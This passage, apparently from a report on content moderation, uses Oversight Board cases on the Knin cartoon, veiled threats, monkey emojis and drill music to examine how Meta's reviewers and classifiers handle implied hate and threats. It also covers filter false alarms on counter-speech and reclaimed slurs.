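An audit can show that a service missed a text, but it rarely shows how the company interpreted its own rule. Published platform decisions sometimes explain this. The most detailed come from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts. The Board can overrule the company.

The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) concerns a video that compared ethnic Serbs to rats without naming them. The video, posted on a Croatian Facebook page, is an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* set in the Croatian city of Knin. A piper leads the rats out of the city and into a tractor, and they disappear forever. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995 in an operation that drove out many Serbs, some of whom fled on tractors. The piper comes from the village where the singer of a well-known anti-Serb song was born.

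The video had over 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times. Meta's reviewers, all Croatian speakers, assessed it about 40 times and found no violation. None of them sent it to the specialist teams that can consider context and intent. After a certain number of these decisions, an automatic system began rejecting new reports without another review.

Failure to understand the references probably does not explain the 40 identical verdicts, because comments under the video showed that ordinary viewers understood it. The board inferred that the reviewers thought the rule required an explicit comparison. It published no explanation from the reviewers, but Meta's account supports this reading. The company had told reviewers to apply the letter of its policy and not to assess intent. When Meta's policy team looked at the video again, it first decided that the video broke only the spirit of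 the rule, because it assumed that the wording did not cover groups identified implicitly. Meta later accepted that the video broke the letter of the rule too.

The board disagreed with the original assumption. The rule forbade comparing people to inferior animals because of their ethnicity, and it did not require the writer to name the group. But the board conceded that the rule's wording did not make this clear, and told Meta to state that implicit references count when people would reasonably understand them.

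Even a classifier that recognised the rats as Serbs would have passed the video if it applied the rule as the reviewers apparently did. The bank would have the same problem with the pension remark if its staff took "recommendations" to mean only direct instructions.

### Threats that need outside evidence

Some rules do cover implied meaning but require evidence that a filter cannot find in the text. Meta's *Violence and incitement*, the company's current policy, forbids veiled threats only when a post has both a threat signal and a context signal. Any of these can be the threat signal:

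- The post expresses a desire for violence in response to a grievance.
- It refers to a past or fictional act of violence in a threatening way.
- It encourages others to carry out violence.
- It reveals or hints at sensitive information, such as where someone lives or works.

The context signal can be local expertise confirming that the post could lead to imminent violence, a report from the target or the target's representative, or the fact that the target is a child. For example, whether "I know which bus you take home" breaks the rule may depend on whether the target reports it. A filter can't determine that from the sentence alone, even if it detects the implied meaning.

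Meta explained in *Case on a veiled threat based on religious beliefs*, an earlier reply to the board, that it did not directly use the speaker's identity or the full audience to decide whether a post was a veiled threat. Both can matter a great deal in detecting a dog whistle, which only part of the audience understands.

The Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* shows the two-signal rule in practice. In July 2024, a member of a group known for attacking activists posted a photograph of a human rights leader, altered so that blood ran down her face. The caption accused non-governmental organisations of financial wrongdoing and of encouraging violent protests. Meta left the post up and later argued that the picture probably meant she had "blood on her hands", which would make it political criticism. The board unanimously found that the post was a veiled threat,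 noting that her hands were not in the picture and that similar accusations had preceded attacks in Peru.

The first reviewer could not have applied the veiled-threat rule, because only Meta's specialist teams may enforce it. Meta neither instructs nor empowers ordinary reviewers to look for violations of such rules. A post can therefore stay online because it never reaches anyone with the authority to judge whether it contains a veiled threat.

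### An emoji with a clear rule against it

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns coded language that Meta's rules already covered. Meta's hate policy names the comparison of Black people to apes, and its guidance for reviewers lists the monkey emoji as a possible way to make that comparison. Yet Meta's classifiers and reviewers left up two posts from May 2025 that used the emoji this way. One was a Brazilian video about football clubs competing for young players, and the other was a comment on an Irish anti-racism video.

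Several separate failures contributed:

- The classifier judged the Brazilian post harmless.
- It could not confidently identify the language of the Irish comment, which was English, so it took no action.
- A fault in Meta's system sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese.
- Reviewers upheld both decisions on appeal, although 62 people had reported the Irish comment.

Better technology could fix some of these faults, but Meta had also chosen to be cautious. It told the board that its classifiers prioritise removing only explicit hate, to limit wrongful removals. A classifier might therefore leave a coded insult online even after recognising it.

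Meta also uses large language models to recheck posts, mainly those that its systems have already marked for removal. The language models did not review either of these posts. Rechecking posts marked for removal can keep harmless ones from being taken down, but it cannot catch implied violations that the first classifier missed.

Meta also trains its classifiers on reports that people have reviewed, so a classifier could learn the same mistake from verdicts like the 40 on the Knin cartoon.

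Meta replied in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026) that its training data already included hateful uses of emojis. It also announced that more advanced AI would help it interpret code words, slang and emojis, alongside its existing classifiers and human reviewers. Meta gave no accuracy figures for the new system in the reply.

These cases cannot show how often such mistakes occur, because the board selects the cases it reviews and tends to choose ones that raise wider questions. Meta reversed its decisions on the Knin cartoon and both emoji posts only after the board took an interest, so similar posts that nobody appealed may still be online. Reviewers may also have correctly judged many hints that never led to a published decision.

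### Irony, reclaimed words and reporting

Meta has reason to be cautious, because a rule against implied meaning lets a moderator punish someone for something they did not say and may not have meant. The objection is strongest for irony, where a moderator who misses the joke may remove a post that mocks the prejudice it appears to express.

Human rights law, which the board uses as its guide, requires rules on speech to be clear enough for people to know in advance what they forbid. This clarity is harder to achieve when a violation depends on an inference. The board's test of reasonable understanding helps, and in the Knin case the board could cite comments and reports as evidence of what viewers had understood. An output filter has no such evidence because it runs before anyone reads the answer.

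The emoji case shows why a simple ban would not work. The board reviewed 150 of the most popular public posts that used the monkey emoji and found that in most of them it accompanied animal videos, memes or light-hearted pranks. In discussions about Black people, some posts used it as an insult, others used it to describe or condemn racism, and some users who appeared to be Black used it humorously about themselves. Meta's reviewers therefore have to consider the whole post.

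When filters get this wrong, much of the harm can fall on the people a rule is meant to protect. Of the false alarms that Hartmann and colleagues read, 6% to 9% were counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up as much as 10% of the false alarms from OpenAI's service but none of those from Google's or Perspective's. Stranisci and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Their comparison covered only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, so the rates for ordinary mentions are probably lower.

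The Oversight Board's *UK Drill Music* (2022) overturned Meta's removal of an Instagram clip announcing a track in drill, a style of rap. The board asked Meta to recognise the importance of artistic expression and to make clear that removing a veiled threat requires two signals. Activists have warned that Meta may mistake violent metaphors in political speech for real threats. Meta's current policy lets users repeat a threat to condemn it or raise awareness, but a moderator still has to recognise that purpose.

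Blocking a chatbot's answer can withhold useful information, though it does not silence a person the way removing their post does. If a teacher asks what a racist emoji means, the answer has to explain the insult, and a filter that reacts to the insult alone would block that answer.

Companies could more easily decide how far to police implied meaning if they measured both the violations they miss and the posts they wrongly remove. In the Peruvian case, the board learned that Meta does not count how many posts it reviews as possible veiled threats. The board asked Meta to assess each year how many threats against human rights defenders it misses and how much political speech it wrongly removes. Meta replied in *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* that such an assessment is difficult because each verdict can depend on regional or historical circumstances. It promised only to look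 for better ways to find posts that its specialists should review.
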